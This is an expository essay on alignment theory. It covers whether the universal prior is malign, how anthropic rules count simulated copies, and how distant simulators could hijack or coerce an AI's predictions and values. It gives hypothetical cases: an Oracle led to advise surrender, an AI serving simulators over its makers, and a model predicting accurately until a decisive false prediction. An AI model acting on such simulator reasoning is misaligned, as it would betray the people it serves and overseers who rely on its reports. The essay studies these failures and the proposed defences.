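ICs_P and ICs_A are the initial conditions of the two universes. Each Ptr is a pointer that gives directions for finding the planet or the simulation within its universe. The first term is the same in both lines. Dai expects the second terms to be similar, because Adversaria's civilization and its computers develop naturally from the initial conditions and need no separate description. If the pointers are similar too, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet, and a trillion of them far outweigh it. He adds that civilizations like Predictoria's must fairly often go on to run such simulations, or those that do will have too little weight to begin with.

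The argument's treatment of the pointers is doubtful. Picking one simulation out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, and each bit halves that simulation's weight, so a trillion simulations need not have more total weight than one. They have Dai's advantage only if picking the real planet out of its universe takes about as many bits as picking one particular simulation out of Adversaria, which might be true if the real planet's universe is large enough.

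Wyeth reduces the question to whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to describe than a pointer to one particular predictor. Under the universal prior, observations could come from the inside of a star or from a dust cloud, so an honest program has to specify that they come from a robot. Adversaria simulates only decision makers, so most of this information doesn't have to be specified separately. Wyeth can't tell which description is longer, but he thinks the pointer can't be much longer than the physics, because Adversaria is full of intelligent life. Anyone who can describe Adversaria can therefore describe intelligence briefly, and needs few additional bits to specify the predictor.

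He also expects the danger to fade. A hypothesis about interference has to specify when the interference happens, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. People on Predictoria would therefore eventually learn that nobody was going to interfere, but this might take many years, and important moments would stay suspect for longer. Dai's simulators could slow this learning by ending each simulation soon after interfering and using the computer to run a new copy.

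### What the agents would have to know and control

A standard way to build the universal prior uses machines that calculate on work tapes and write their results on an output tape that they can't read. Agents who lived on the work tapes would never see the output. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple machine with the same work-tape physics that writes a 0. One critic of Christiano concludes that the agents could not know which of their actions affected the output, or in which direction. If their program had predicted well so far, they could best keep its weight by carrying on as before.

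Christiano answers that the agents don't need to be sure, because they could try many possible channels at once, for instance by controlling the most energetic events in their universe or by arranging matter into clumps the size of stars. An honest program needs a strange channel too, because nothing in physics singles out the bits recorded by one camera on Earth. With numbers he chose arbitrarily, a random rule for extracting bits from a universe might read that camera with probability 2^−1000 and the most energetic events with probability 2^−600, which would put the agents 400 bits ahead. The real figures could be very different, but a complicated channel makes both kinds of program longer.

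The critic has another reason to think that malign programs do not make up the bulk of the prior. The agents gain weight by imitating worlds in which somebody bases important decisions on the prior. A simple program could select the same worlds mechanically, with nobody inside to turn on the user later. A sceptic in the discussion guessed how many bits each route would need:

| Requirement | Range | Best guess |
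|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 10–50 | 18 |
| Output has not begun before they are ready | 10–30 | 18 |
| They guess well which output they control | 18–150 | 40 |
| They decide to imitate the worlds that matter | 8–35 | 15 |
| They decide to lie at the crucial moment | 1–12 | 5 |
| *Total for the agents* | 47–277 | 96 |
| *A program that selects the worlds mechanically* | 18–100 | 30 |

By the best guesses, the agents need 66 more bits, which would make them about 10^20 times less likely. But the ranges overlap so much that the agents could instead need 53 fewer bits. Christiano doubts that the mechanical program could be so short, because it would have to contain a description of the universal prior. He argues that in most simple languages, even a basic interpreter takes more code than the simplest universes. The critic replies that evolving agents out of simple physics is likely to be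 just as wasteful.

The universal prior is uncomputable, which causes a different problem. The agents live inside a computer program, so they cannot simulate anybody who uses the real universal prior. They can simulate people who use an approximation, but a practical approximation would favour programs that answer quickly and give almost no weight to one that runs a universe for billions of years before it prints anything. The agents could then influence the ideal prior, which nobody can use, but not the approximations that people do use. A full simulation of a user would also have to include the user's own run of the agents' program. That copy would always lag behind, so by the time the agents learned which of their actions the user had read, those actions would be long past.

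Defenders answer that the agents can reason about the user without simulating everything. One of ten experts who advise a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. Chess programs choose good moves although they represent the later stages of their opponent's thinking very crudely. A formal device called a reflective oracle can also answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. It answers randomly where any definite answer would contradict itself. But when agents act on the oracle's answers, many different outcomes can be consistent, and the theory gives the agents no way to choose among them. Without a mathematical model of the whole situation, nobody can say whether the agents' message would reach the user.

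The agents might also decide that the plan was not worth the computing power. Xu replies that they would need a roughly fixed amount and could use the results to influence many worlds, and that some universes may have computing power to spare. Christiano admitted that if accurate prediction required an exact simulation of history, and this took a great deal of computing power, the universal prior might be harmless once the AI had conditioned it on real data.

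If there are many civilizations with different aims, their influence might cancel out. Xu doubts that it would, because every extra bit halves a program's weight, so the simplest civilization that cares about a particular decision may dominate. A hundred equally strong civilizations could also share the influence by each acting with a probability of 1%. Even perfect cancellation would not be very reassuring, because manipulators would need to hold most of the weight before competition made further manipulation pointless, and the AI's predictions would then come mostly from them.

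### Priors that also penalize slow programs

Agents take a long time to evolve, so an obvious fix is to penalize running time. The *speed prior* adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a program that takes 2^100 steps is penalized by about 100 bits. Xu thinks this might let honest programs outweigh manipulative ones. But he also reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, that a fast program can search for another program and run it, without selecting that second program for speed. The second program might then have time for manipulation.

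A commenter on Wyeth's essay prefers a firm limit, under which the AI considers only programs shorter than N bits that finish within T steps. This version is computable and still bounds total error relative to the best program within the limits. Another commenter objects that our universe takes far too much computation to simulate within such limits, so it would not be among the hypotheses. The AI would instead have to find some other program that predicted well, and this could be a learning algorithm with goals of its own, which could predict accurately until the moment when one false prediction mattered.

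Xu also considers using very precise historical data to choose the machine at random. Agents who couldn't predict the choice would lose the factor of a million to a billion that they gain from targeting. This assumes that they find our history hard to simulate and that civilizations favoured by different machines do not cooperate.

### An honest oracle with the same fault

David Matolcsi (2024) makes the argument without the universal prior in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. In his thought experiment, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that always gives its honest best prediction. Hostile aliens demand territory, and people ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the decision ten years later if they fight, and if they give in. By ordinary calculation, humanity would win the war and be glad to have fought it.

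The Oracle reasons that crucial decisions like this are rare in reality, but that simulating an Oracle facing one would take few resources. There could be millions of simulated Oracles for each real one, so it is probably simulated. Civilizations might run such simulations to influence real Oracles that reason this way. The Oracle calculates that the aliens' values are more common than human values among possible civilizations. The simulators will therefore probably show it an approving President if it recommends surrender and a disapproving one if it recommends war. It predicts that the President will approve of surrender, and people who trust the Oracle give up their territory.

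Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was asking for a probability. Suppose the Oracle gives a one-in-a-million chance that it is in the real world, but the decision matters a billion times more there, because the fate of whole planets depends on it. Weighted by importance, the real case counts 10^−6 × 10^9 = 1,000 times as much as the simulated one, so people should fight. An AI that is still working out what people value would have trouble making this correction, since it would need to know how much different outcomes matter.

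In this argument, the universal prior is one way to count observers when there are infinitely many. Under this prior, a simulation has a large weight because it is easy to describe, rather than because there are many copies. Repairs that depend on the details of program length would not help the Oracle. But Matolcsi doubts that any version of the argument will matter in practice, at least in the intermediate term, because people will first meet more ordinary difficulties in building a truthful oracle.

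### A predictor outside the world

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument. He thought that if correct reasoning leads the AI to take simulators seriously, people should do the same, and that it is wrong to call this an attack. He partly changed his mind after conversations at a 2025 conference on agent foundations, and now thinks the universal prior contains a mistake. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is a physical part of it, but the universal prior gives no special weight to hypotheses in which the data reach a predictor. An AI with this prior would therefore find it very surprising that its observations came from a robot's sensors rather than from a rock. It would give too much weight to the hypothesis that a civilization is deliberately simulating predictors, because that would explain the surprising observations.

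Wyeth compares this to a person who thinks of her mind as separate from the physical world and is amazed to be a conscious being instead of a rock. This person concludes that a conscious creator must have made the universe with her in mind, and that she had better find out what he wants.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, makes a similar diagnosis in a review of Xu's essay, but thinks the problem extends far beyond the universal prior. In her example, wizards summon an enormously intelligent being to save their world. It soon understands their physics, but not why it is itself instead of someone else in their world. Then it realizes that many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate exactly this scene from its point of view. It concludes that these civilizations are its real summoners and serves them instead of the wizards. To reason this way, the being needs only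 a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and enough intelligence to think about other universes. Many kinds of powerful AI, including neural networks, might have all three. Kosoy thinks a robust defence probably has to change the form of the AI's hypotheses, so that they describe a world that contains the AI.

Somebody replied to Kosoy that no argument about other universes would persuade him to stab his family, and that an AI could refuse to act whenever its motives conflicted like this. The answer was that an AI that stopped for every slight conflict would never do anything. If it tolerated slight conflicts, it would act on the malign hypotheses, because it would consider them astronomically more likely than the true one.

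A direct way to include an agent in its own model of the world is to have it predict its actions with the same prior it uses for its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that does this, and proves that it can fail to learn a trivial environment in which every observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, which no computer could generate and the agent might never choose, the probability it gives to the observations falls towards zero. Rescaling the prior so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1 lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

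Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle. This version can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, but it still needs unlimited computation. Their theorems are about learning, so they do not show whether manipulators would have less influence over such an agent.

In his essay on Christiano's argument, Wyeth lists what would have to be true for the manipulation to succeed. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there rather than be written into its program. This must happen fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be too long. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other possible universes, have a lot of computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators whose behaviour they can't fully compute. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and its AI must be able to reason about Adversaria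 at all. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

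## Anthropic uncertainty: where the AI takes itself to be

Matolcsi's Oracle concluded that it was probably in a simulation because it expected simulated Oracles to outnumber real ones by millions to one. That conclusion required a rule for turning numbers of observers into probabilities, and people disagree about the right rule. An AI will need such a rule more often than a person does, because software is easy to copy. Developers may run an AI a thousand times on the same input, or test it in a simulation of a situation it will face later. Each copy then has the same evidence, so the AI could not work out which copy it is even from a complete description of the world.

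### Two rules for counting observers

In an example with invented numbers, world A contains one AI. World B contains the same AI and 999 simulated copies of it, all with the same evidence. Before the AI takes its own existence into account, A has a probability of 99% and B has 1%. How confident should the AI be that it is one of the copies?

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, defines the two most popular rules. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), an observer reasons as if it were a random pick from all the observers it might be, in all the possible worlds. Each candidate's weight is the probability of its world:

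- the AI in A: 0.99
- the original in B: 0.01
- the copies in B: 999 × 0.01 = 9.99

The weights add up to 10.99, so the AI gives a probability of 9.99 / 10.99, or about 91%, to being a copy.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), the observer keeps the ordinary probabilities of the worlds and reasons as if it were picked at random from the observers in its *reference class* who exist in whichever world is real. If the class contains only these AIs, the probability of being a copy is 0.01 × 999 / 1,000, or about 1%.

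That answer depends heavily on the reference class. If the class also includes eight billion people in each world, a random member is about 1,000 times as likely to be one of these AIs in B as in A. An AI that finds it is one of them therefore has strong evidence for B, and SSA also gives about 91%. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, objects that the choice of class is arbitrary and that reference classes don't correspond to anything physically real.

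SSA also leads to the Doomsday argument. If the reference class is all humans who ever live, we are more likely to find ourselves this early in history if few humans are still to come. SSA therefore makes early extinction more probable than ordinary evidence about the risks would. SIA cancels this effect but has an embarrassing consequence, which Bostrom illustrated with a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists are about to test whether the universe has a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary because SIA already favors the larger universe by a trillion trillion to one. He will keep betting on the larger universe even after strong experimental evidence against it.

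Armstrong points out that the philosopher's confidence depends on how many philosophers with his evidence each universe contains, not on the total number of observers. If each universe contained only one such philosopher, SIA would give him no reason to prefer either universe. SIA likewise makes an AI favour worlds with many copies of *itself*, however many other observers they contain. Both rules fail when there are infinitely many observers, and SIA fails even when only the *expected* number is infinite.

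### When only the original can do much

An AI that knows its values can often act sensibly without settling any of this. Suppose the original controls a planet, and acting as the original is worth V if that is what the AI is. If it is really a copy, acting as the original costs it s, perhaps a small reward inside the simulation. Under SIA it should act as the original if

(1.00 / 10.99) × V > (9.99 / 10.99) × s

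which means that V must be more than 9.99 times s. Under SSA, V need only be more than about 0.01 times s. If V is a million times s, the AI should act as the original under either rule. If copies can't affect anything it cares about, s is zero, and it should act as the original however small the probability of being the original.

This calculation counts only the AI's own action, as causal decision theory would. But all thousand AIs in B run the same program on the same evidence, so they will all choose alike. An evidential reasoner takes that into account and subtracts 999 × s if B is real. For an AI that cares equally about what happens to every copy, the number of times by which V must exceed s is:

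| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 0.01 | 9.99 |
| SIA | 9.99 | 909 |

The evidential reasoner with SIA counts the copies twice, once in the high probability it gives to B and again in the 999 losses. The two equal entries illustrate a pattern Armstrong describes, in which an evidential reasoner with SSA usually makes the same choices as a causal reasoner with SIA. An AI's designers could not tell from its behaviour which of the two combinations it used.

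Wei Dai's thought experiment in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* shows that the best guess can differ from the answer a person thinks is most likely. A scientist has uploaded a man's brain to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. He will support the man's family if the man guesses correctly whether it shows 0. If it shows 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of the man before asking, and all the copies will give the same answer. Counting copies gives a probability of (0.1 × 91) / (0.1 × 91 + 0.9 × 1), or 91%, that the die shows 0. But guessing "not 0" gets the family its money nine times out of ten, however many copies make the guess. Dai would therefore guess "not 0". A commenter replied that the 91% could still be correct, provided the man remembered that the family is paid once per universe and not once per copy.

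In other cases the copies' small effects do add up. *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* points out that if there are many simulations of us, each good deed we do in the short run happens many times over. Even a small chance of this makes short-term help more important relative to shaping the far future, although the essay's rough estimate still favours the far future by several orders of magnitude. If world B had a trillion copies instead of 999, the 9.99 in the table would become about ten billion. An AI could still be right to act as the original, but it would need to know a good deal about V and s to be sure.

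### Choosing without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong proposes working out the best decision directly, without asking which observer one is. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, they offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The problem is to find the most she should pay for each coupon.

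Armstrong asks what Beauty would want on Sunday, before anything has happened. Suppose all her money goes to a cause that she supports whenever she is awake. If she always buys at a price of £x, she buys twice after tails and once after heads, so the expected gain in pounds is

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should buy below about 67p, as if she thought tails had a probability of 2/3, which is SIA's answer. If she cares instead about the *average* gain of her awakenings, averaging halves the tails term and the total is ½ − x, so she should buy below 50p, which is SSA's answer. Selfish Beauties may do either, depending on whether they care about one particular body or about whoever has their psychology.

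The same method makes the stakes calculation exact. Seen from outside, an AI that acts as the original gains V in both worlds and loses 999 × s in B, which has a probability of 1%. If the AI cares about the total, acting as the original is worthwhile only if V is more than 9.99 times s, a threshold that no longer depends on the probability of being a copy. If it cares about the average over all the AIs in a world, V need only be more than about 0.01 times s.

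To extend this to non-identical agents, Armstrong defines a *linking* as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true. For two identical agents, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "We will choose differently" is not, because both would reason from it in the same way and make the same choice. An agent that follows *anthropic decision theory* adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same. It then maximizes expected utility given those linkings, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. Armstrong regards this as updateless decision theory applied to anthropic problems. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether a causal reasoner could instead justify the policy that is best in advance by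 changing its beliefs about where it is.

The theory makes the earlier puzzles less strange. A selfish philosopher will bet on the two universes only at even odds, because he doesn't care what the other philosophers win. An altruistic one will bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, but only because a trillion trillion philosophers will collect if he is right. Someone who cares about average welfare may prefer a bet that pays £1 if an unrelated event happens to one that pays £1 if humanity survives, even if both events are equally likely, because £1 raises the average less in a larger population. That preference could be mistaken for a fear of doom.

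The theory has a serious drawback for an AI that doesn't yet know its values. It replaces a question about probabilities with questions about how much copies matter to each other and whether to add up welfare or average it, which are among the things the AI is supposed to learn from the idealized process. Agents that differ, such as copies of an AI that have received slightly different data, may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperation, and Armstrong assumes an agreed method without supplying one. A causal decision theorist may also object to some of the reasoning for selfish agents, which treats the copies' choices as linked although none of them causes another. Armstrong answers that even a causal reasoner would want future copies of itself to reason this way.

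### Weighting observers by program length

UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", is another way to count observers, based on the universal prior. Dai devised it and later abandoned it, and Hal Finney's *UD + ASSA* (2005) summarizes it. It weights each observer by the universal prior probability of its experiences, so the weight depends on the programs that produce them. If these programs describe a world and then point to the observer, as in Dai's comparison of Predictoria and Adversaria, observers who are easier to find have more weight.

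In the example with 999 copies, suppose the directions to the original take 30 bits. If the directions to each copy also take 30 bits, the AI assigns a probability of about 91% to being a copy, as under SIA. But it may take 30 bits to find the computer that runs the copies and another 10 to pick out one copy. Each copy then has 1/1,024 of the original's weight, and the probability of being a copy falls to about 1%, as under SSA. If the computer is so easy to find that the directions to each copy take only 20 bits in total, the probability is above 99.9%. A commenter on Dai's die example raised the same issue, since it takes about 6.5 extra bits to specify one of 90 clones.

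UDASSA has an advantage in infinite worlds because the weights of infinitely many observers can still add up to a finite number. However, it may give two identical copies different weights because one has a shorter serial number. Nobody knows the shortest description that locates a real observer, either, so it is hard to say what the rule implies outside invented examples.

Dai stopped treating the universal prior as an objective measure, partly because it depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and partly because computable structures are only a small part of mathematics. He worried that somebody would program UDASSA into an AI, which then couldn't believe in an uncomputable phenomenon whatever evidence it saw. He also came to think that the prior's weights could express how much one cares about different outcomes. If so, choosing an anthropic rule is partly a choice of values, and the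 AI would need to learn the rule from the same people whose values it was using the rule to find.

### Which makers, and which worlds

An anthropic mistake could make the AI serve the wrong people. Suppose the AI is instructed to do what its makers would want on reflection, and it counts the simulators as the makers of the copies in B. In the wetland example, suppose the original's makers would treasure the wetland, so draining it is worth −50, while the simulators would want a city in their simulation, which is worth 10. Under SSA, the AI expects 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 50, or about −49.4, from draining the wetland, so it leaves the wetland alone. Under SIA, it expects 0.909 × 10 − 0.091 × 50, or about 4.5, so it builds the city. If it is the original, it has then destroyed a real wetland its makers would have treasured.

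Weighting each case by its importance, as Matolcsi suggested for the Oracle, would not settle the matter, because the simulators may not agree that a real wetland matters more than a simulated city.

Much of the trouble comes from the word "makers", which can refer to different people for different copies of the AI. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but want different things if they live in different countries. Similarly, copies of an AI that pursues "what my makers want" may have conflicting goals even though they run the same program. Designers could replace the phrase with a description of particular people, as Christiano did when he started from one person's brain data. A simulated person with the same brain would presumably reach the same verdict, so it would matter much less which copy the AI was. This assumes that the data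 come from a real person and that nobody has tampered with them.

Anthropic rules can also change what the AI believes about the people it has correctly identified. In the ten-bit example, the model of humanity that predicted indifference to the wetland was 1,024 times as likely as the one that predicted people would treasure it. Suppose people in the second model are also more cautious and would run 1,000 test copies of the AI, while people in the first would run only one. SIA multiplies the odds for the second model by 1,000, making the two almost equally likely. The AI's estimate of the value of draining the wetland falls from about 9.9 to about −20, although it has learned nothing new about what people think of wetlands. Under SSA, with only these AIs in the reference class, the estimate stays at 9.9, and more brain scans would not show which rule is right.

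### Anthropic capture

Bostrom considered using an AI's uncertainty about where it is to keep it under control, an idea he called *anthropic capture*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his book, explains that the AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways the simulators will reward. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. It also cites an essay by AI alignment researcher Nate Soares, who argued that decision theory is not going to save us.

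The stakes calculation suggests that capture could work on an AI that knows what it wants if the simulators ask the original to give up very little. A modest reward inside a simulation will not persuade the AI if good behaviour would make the original give up nearly everything it could achieve. But suppose the simulators want the AI to leave Earth alone, and the original would lose only a billionth of what it could otherwise achieve by doing so. A causal reasoner using SIA with the numbers above would comply for a reward of about a ten-billionth of what the original could otherwise achieve. Under SSA, the reward would have to be about a thousand times larger. The AI would also have to believe that such simulations exist, and that rival simulators are not rewarding the opposite behaviour. An AI that is still working out its values can't compare the reward with the loss in this way, and simulators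 might be able to influence what it thinks its values are.

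## How simulators could corrupt a model of idealized humans

Simulators could bribe an AI that is still looking for its values, and they may also be able to supply those values. Suppose designers tell an AI to do what the people its data comes from would want on reflection. If the AI comes to believe that a simulator produces its data, it will also believe that the simulator created those people and determined what they want.

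### Probable environment hacking

Yudkowsky describes this attack in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* and calls it "probable environment hacking". His example is an AI with a "do what I mean" goal. The AI looks for its programmers among the causes of the keystrokes it perceives, models them, and cares about what the modelled programmers really wanted. A distant superintelligence could run so many copies of this AI that a simulation becomes the most likely explanation of the keystrokes. It could then choose what the programmers in that simulation want.

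Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default under three conditions:

- The AI reasons about the causes of its observations and treats itself as part of the world.
- It thinks that distant superintelligences probably follow logical decision theories and care about what happens in its part of the universe.
- A change in its beliefs about its surroundings can change what it is trying to achieve.

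The condition about decision theory is needed because the harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, which sends nothing to the AI. A superintelligence that used causal decision theory would see no point in running the simulations, since they have no physical effect on the AI. One that used logical decision theory may treat its choice as linked to what the AI predicts about it, and run the simulations for that reason. An AI that understands this will predict the simulations and change its beliefs. Simulating an early AI takes few resources, and the superintelligence could gain everything that the real AI might later control. It would do even better if the AI expected the simulations and nobody had to run them.

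In Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal, which led to the idea of anthropic capture, the roles are reversed, and people run the simulations to deter a hostile AI. The AI keeps its goal, and the simulators can only make it an offer. Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists ways the plan could fail. The AI might be unable to conceive of being in a simulation, or might ignore coercion as a matter of policy. Other simulation arguments might also outweigh the intended one, and then nobody could predict what the AI would do. Designers of a value-extrapolating AI would welcome only the first two of these failures.

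### Mu and the mumans

Kosoy gives a version in which the AI learns values from behaviour. She imagines an alien superintelligence, Mu, with a strong incentive to simulate the AI. The simulation contains "mumans", who look and act like humans but whose real values are Mu's. An AI that thinks it is probably in Mu's simulation will conclude that the people it observes are mumans, even if it has correctly recorded everything they do.

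She offered the example in reply to Christiano. She argued that any realistic AI has to reason abstractly about a world too complex for it to simulate, so it can also reason abstractly about Mu.

If the AI already knew its values, the stakes calculation would usually tell it to act as an original, and Kosoy accepts this. But the AI doesn't know its values yet, and its beliefs about Mu affect what it takes them to be. Let T stand for "the people I serve would treasure the wetland". Then

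P(T) = P(outside) × P(T | outside) + P(simulated) × P(T | simulated)

Suppose the AI assigns a 1% probability to being outside any simulation. From studying humans, it estimates an 80% chance that real people would treasure the wetland, but it thinks there is only a 1% chance that mumans would. Its overall probability that the wetland would be treasured is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.8%. With the usual payoffs of 10 and −50, the AI expects about 8.9 from draining the wetland, so it builds the city. Using only what it knew about real people, it would have expected −38.

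Weighting the two cases by their importance won't help either, because Mu could design mumans who care a billion times as much about everything.

One participant in the discussion argued for the obvious repair, which is to drop the second half of the formula. The participant reasoned that simulated AIs would recover Mu's values, but real AIs that refused to consider simulations would recover human ones, and Mu could influence them only if they let it. The reply was that nobody knows how to specify which hypotheses to drop. The AI's hypotheses are programs that predict its data, and nothing marks the ones that contain somebody like Mu. The participant agreed that they had overlooked this difficulty.

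A crude filter would also remove some true hypotheses. Developers test AIs in simulated environments, and an AI that could not believe it was in a simulation would misunderstand those tests.

### A fitted model that stops behaving like the person

Christiano's formalization identifies a particular person by brain data, so it doesn't depend on who the AI thinks its makers are. But it relies on H, the model that best explains the data, and H could contain simulators.

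Suppose the shortest program that fits the data simulates a universe whose inhabitants deliberately output that data. A search for the simplest explanation will then choose this program as H. The definition moves H into the hypothetical environment, which has an unlimited computer. The inhabitants will easily notice the change, because no real person was ever scanned in such an environment. From then on they can output whatever they want, including a utility function that serves them.

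In Mu's case, the AI draws a wrong conclusion about who the people in front of it are. Here, the AI may pursue the simulators' goal without making any mistake, because U is *defined* as the output of the best-fitting program. Even an AI with perfect knowledge of U would pursue that goal, so better reasoning can't solve the problem once the definition is fixed.

The model can also go wrong without any simulators. If nothing in ten hours of scans depends on whether the person forms lasting memories, a program that leaves such memories out would be shorter and fit just as well. In the hypothetical environment, the modelled person would then begin the same reflection again every morning. More varied data would expose this omission, but a program containing agents could keep matching new data until the recording stopped.

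### Learning from failed predictions

In the comments under the Arbital article, Christiano distinguishes two regimes. In the *weak regime*, beliefs about simulations lead the AI to make a small number of mistakes, which people correct. The total damage is limited as long as a few mistakes can't be disastrous. Christiano considers even that condition very hard to meet, because the mistakes could occur in every prediction system at once and continue until somebody intervened. In the *strong regime*, the AI is perhaps 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano regards that as a failure of learning, since one would hope that after a hundred wrong predictions the AI had learned that it was not in a simulation.

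An ordinary Bayesian would learn much faster than that. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 on an honest hypothesis that predicts every observation correctly. It can assign a probability of one half or less to at most 16 of the outcomes that occur, because a 17th would require the honest hypothesis to have started at 1 in 131,072 or lower. To be wrong thousands of times, the AI must somehow recover its confidence after each failure.

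An AI that counts observers could keep believing it is probably in a simulation even after its predictions repeatedly fail. Suppose that before every decision, simulators start 99,999 new copies of the AI with all its memories, including those of failed predictions. Whenever the AI counts the observers who have its present evidence, it finds one original and 99,999 copies. Its past failures don't change the count, because the copies remember them too. Christiano considers giving all observers equal weight a critical failure of learning in itself. AIXI would not weight them equally, because its hypotheses include predictors that reject the simulation argument, and some of these are quite simple.

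One respondent questioned whether the AI's belief would be an error. If the AI can predict the superintelligence well enough to detect a bluff, the superintelligence has the resources to run millions of real copies. A defence that removes only false beliefs would then fail, because the AI would be right about how many copies exist. Christiano doubts that "true" and "false" are the right words. Either way, reasoning that is correct for most of the AI's copies doesn't help people outside the simulations, because their future depends on the original.

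An AI can also learn too late that a prediction was wrong. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes how simulators could make the AI predict that something wonderful will happen if it replaces itself with a different AI and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself and nothing wonderful happens, but by then the new AI is in control and serves the simulators. Like the agent that believed in Hell, an AI that obeys a threat won't even see a prediction fail.

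Learning from failure is therefore a reasonable defence for everyday predictions that people can check, but a poor one for a single irreversible decision. It protects H even less, because nobody can check H's output against a real person's idealized reflection.

### Keeping simulators out of the AI's thoughts

Yudkowsky recommends that an AI that isn't fully autonomous not think about distant superintelligences at all, and he hopes for alarms that would sound if it started to. He also advises caution about designs in which a false belief about the environment is enough to cause a catastrophe, with no check that depends on a direct input to the AI. One such check is a switch that makes the AI stop when it is on. Simulators can't convince the AI that the switch is off while its programmers are holding it on.

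Christiano replied that trying to keep sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that humans can imagine was pretty futile. He was more hopeful about straightforward ways to prevent the problem, and he did not think people should focus on such strange failures before dealing with more ordinary ones.

How practical the ban is probably depends on the AI's job. An AI can design batteries without reasoning about other universes. Avoiding the subject is harder for an AI that predicts what people would conclude with unlimited time and computing power, because those people may well consider simulators themselves. Such an AI would also be close to the fully autonomous kind that Yudkowsky exempts from his advice. A switch could still stop it from acting, but would not help it work out what people value.

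Another way to exclude simulators is to build the exclusion into the prior. In 2007, Nelson worried that an AI's creators might program it with an axiom that its world was not a simulation. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called metacosmology, which would study what simple universes with intelligent life are like, what their inhabitants want and what resources they have. With enough of this knowledge, designers might engineer an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. Kosoy warns that this may be very difficult in practice. The knowledge could also be dangerous, because potential simulators can more easily blackmail people who can describe them accurately.

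### Limiting what hypotheses may compute

Another defence is to penalize hypotheses that need a lot of computation, as the speed prior does. Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) applies this idea to an AI that answers questions for an operator in a closed room. The AI tries to maximize only its rewards in the current episode, and those rewards stop if the operator leaves, so it should have no reason to seek power outside the room. But it might adopt a model of the world in which its reward depends on something outside the room, such as what later happens to the computer memory that stores the reward. Cohen's original prior gave such models less weight or made them run out of computing time.

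Cohen offered prizes for criticism, and the largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for objecting that a program containing aliens who predict accurately might be short. Christiano won $35 for suggesting that simulated aliens could turn simple but slow models of the world into fast approximations. That would weaken a limit on computation, since the aliens' program could predict well and still run fast enough to stay within the limit.

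The version published in 2020 has a different prior and depends on a "Space Requirements Assumption", which is roughly that an accurate model needs more memory if it includes the effects of the AI's actions outside the room. Cohen and his colleagues tested this assumption empirically. The theorem guarantees only that the AI will *eventually* be unambitious. Christiano objected that a guarantee about the distant future is much easier to obtain than safety before then, because any model that keeps predicting wrongly will eventually lose its influence.

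Cohen's AI would also be a strange choice for extrapolating values. It learns to give answers that the operator rewards, so if asked what humanity would want on reflection, it will give an answer that sounds good to the operator. The limit itself could be useful in Christiano's construction, where H only has to stay within it while reproducing the data and may run for much longer afterwards. But a strict limit would exclude detailed brain simulations along with alien civilizations, and the imitations that remained might soon stop resembling the person.

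### Describing the world from outside

Kosoy thinks the trouble starts with hypotheses that predict the AI's own observations directly. She gives the example of somebody throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might suppose that the laws of physics hold until every pixel goes black, and then change. A physicist would find this absurd, because the laws of nature don't refer to any particular camera. But if the AI's hypotheses are about its own pixels, "every pixel is black" is a simple event, so the hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics. Such an AI would also need only a slightly more complicated hypothesis to predict that the world will change when it is asked its most important question.

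*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* is her attempt to remove this special position. The AI's hypotheses describe the whole world, including the AI, from a bird's-eye view. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define a mathematical operation called the bridge transform, which determines which computations a hypothetical universe carries out. The AI looks for places where the universe runs the AI's own program, and the inputs that the program receives there are what it should expect to observe. ("Infra-Bayesian" refers to a way of handling worlds too complex to be among the AI's hypotheses. It replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value over the set.)

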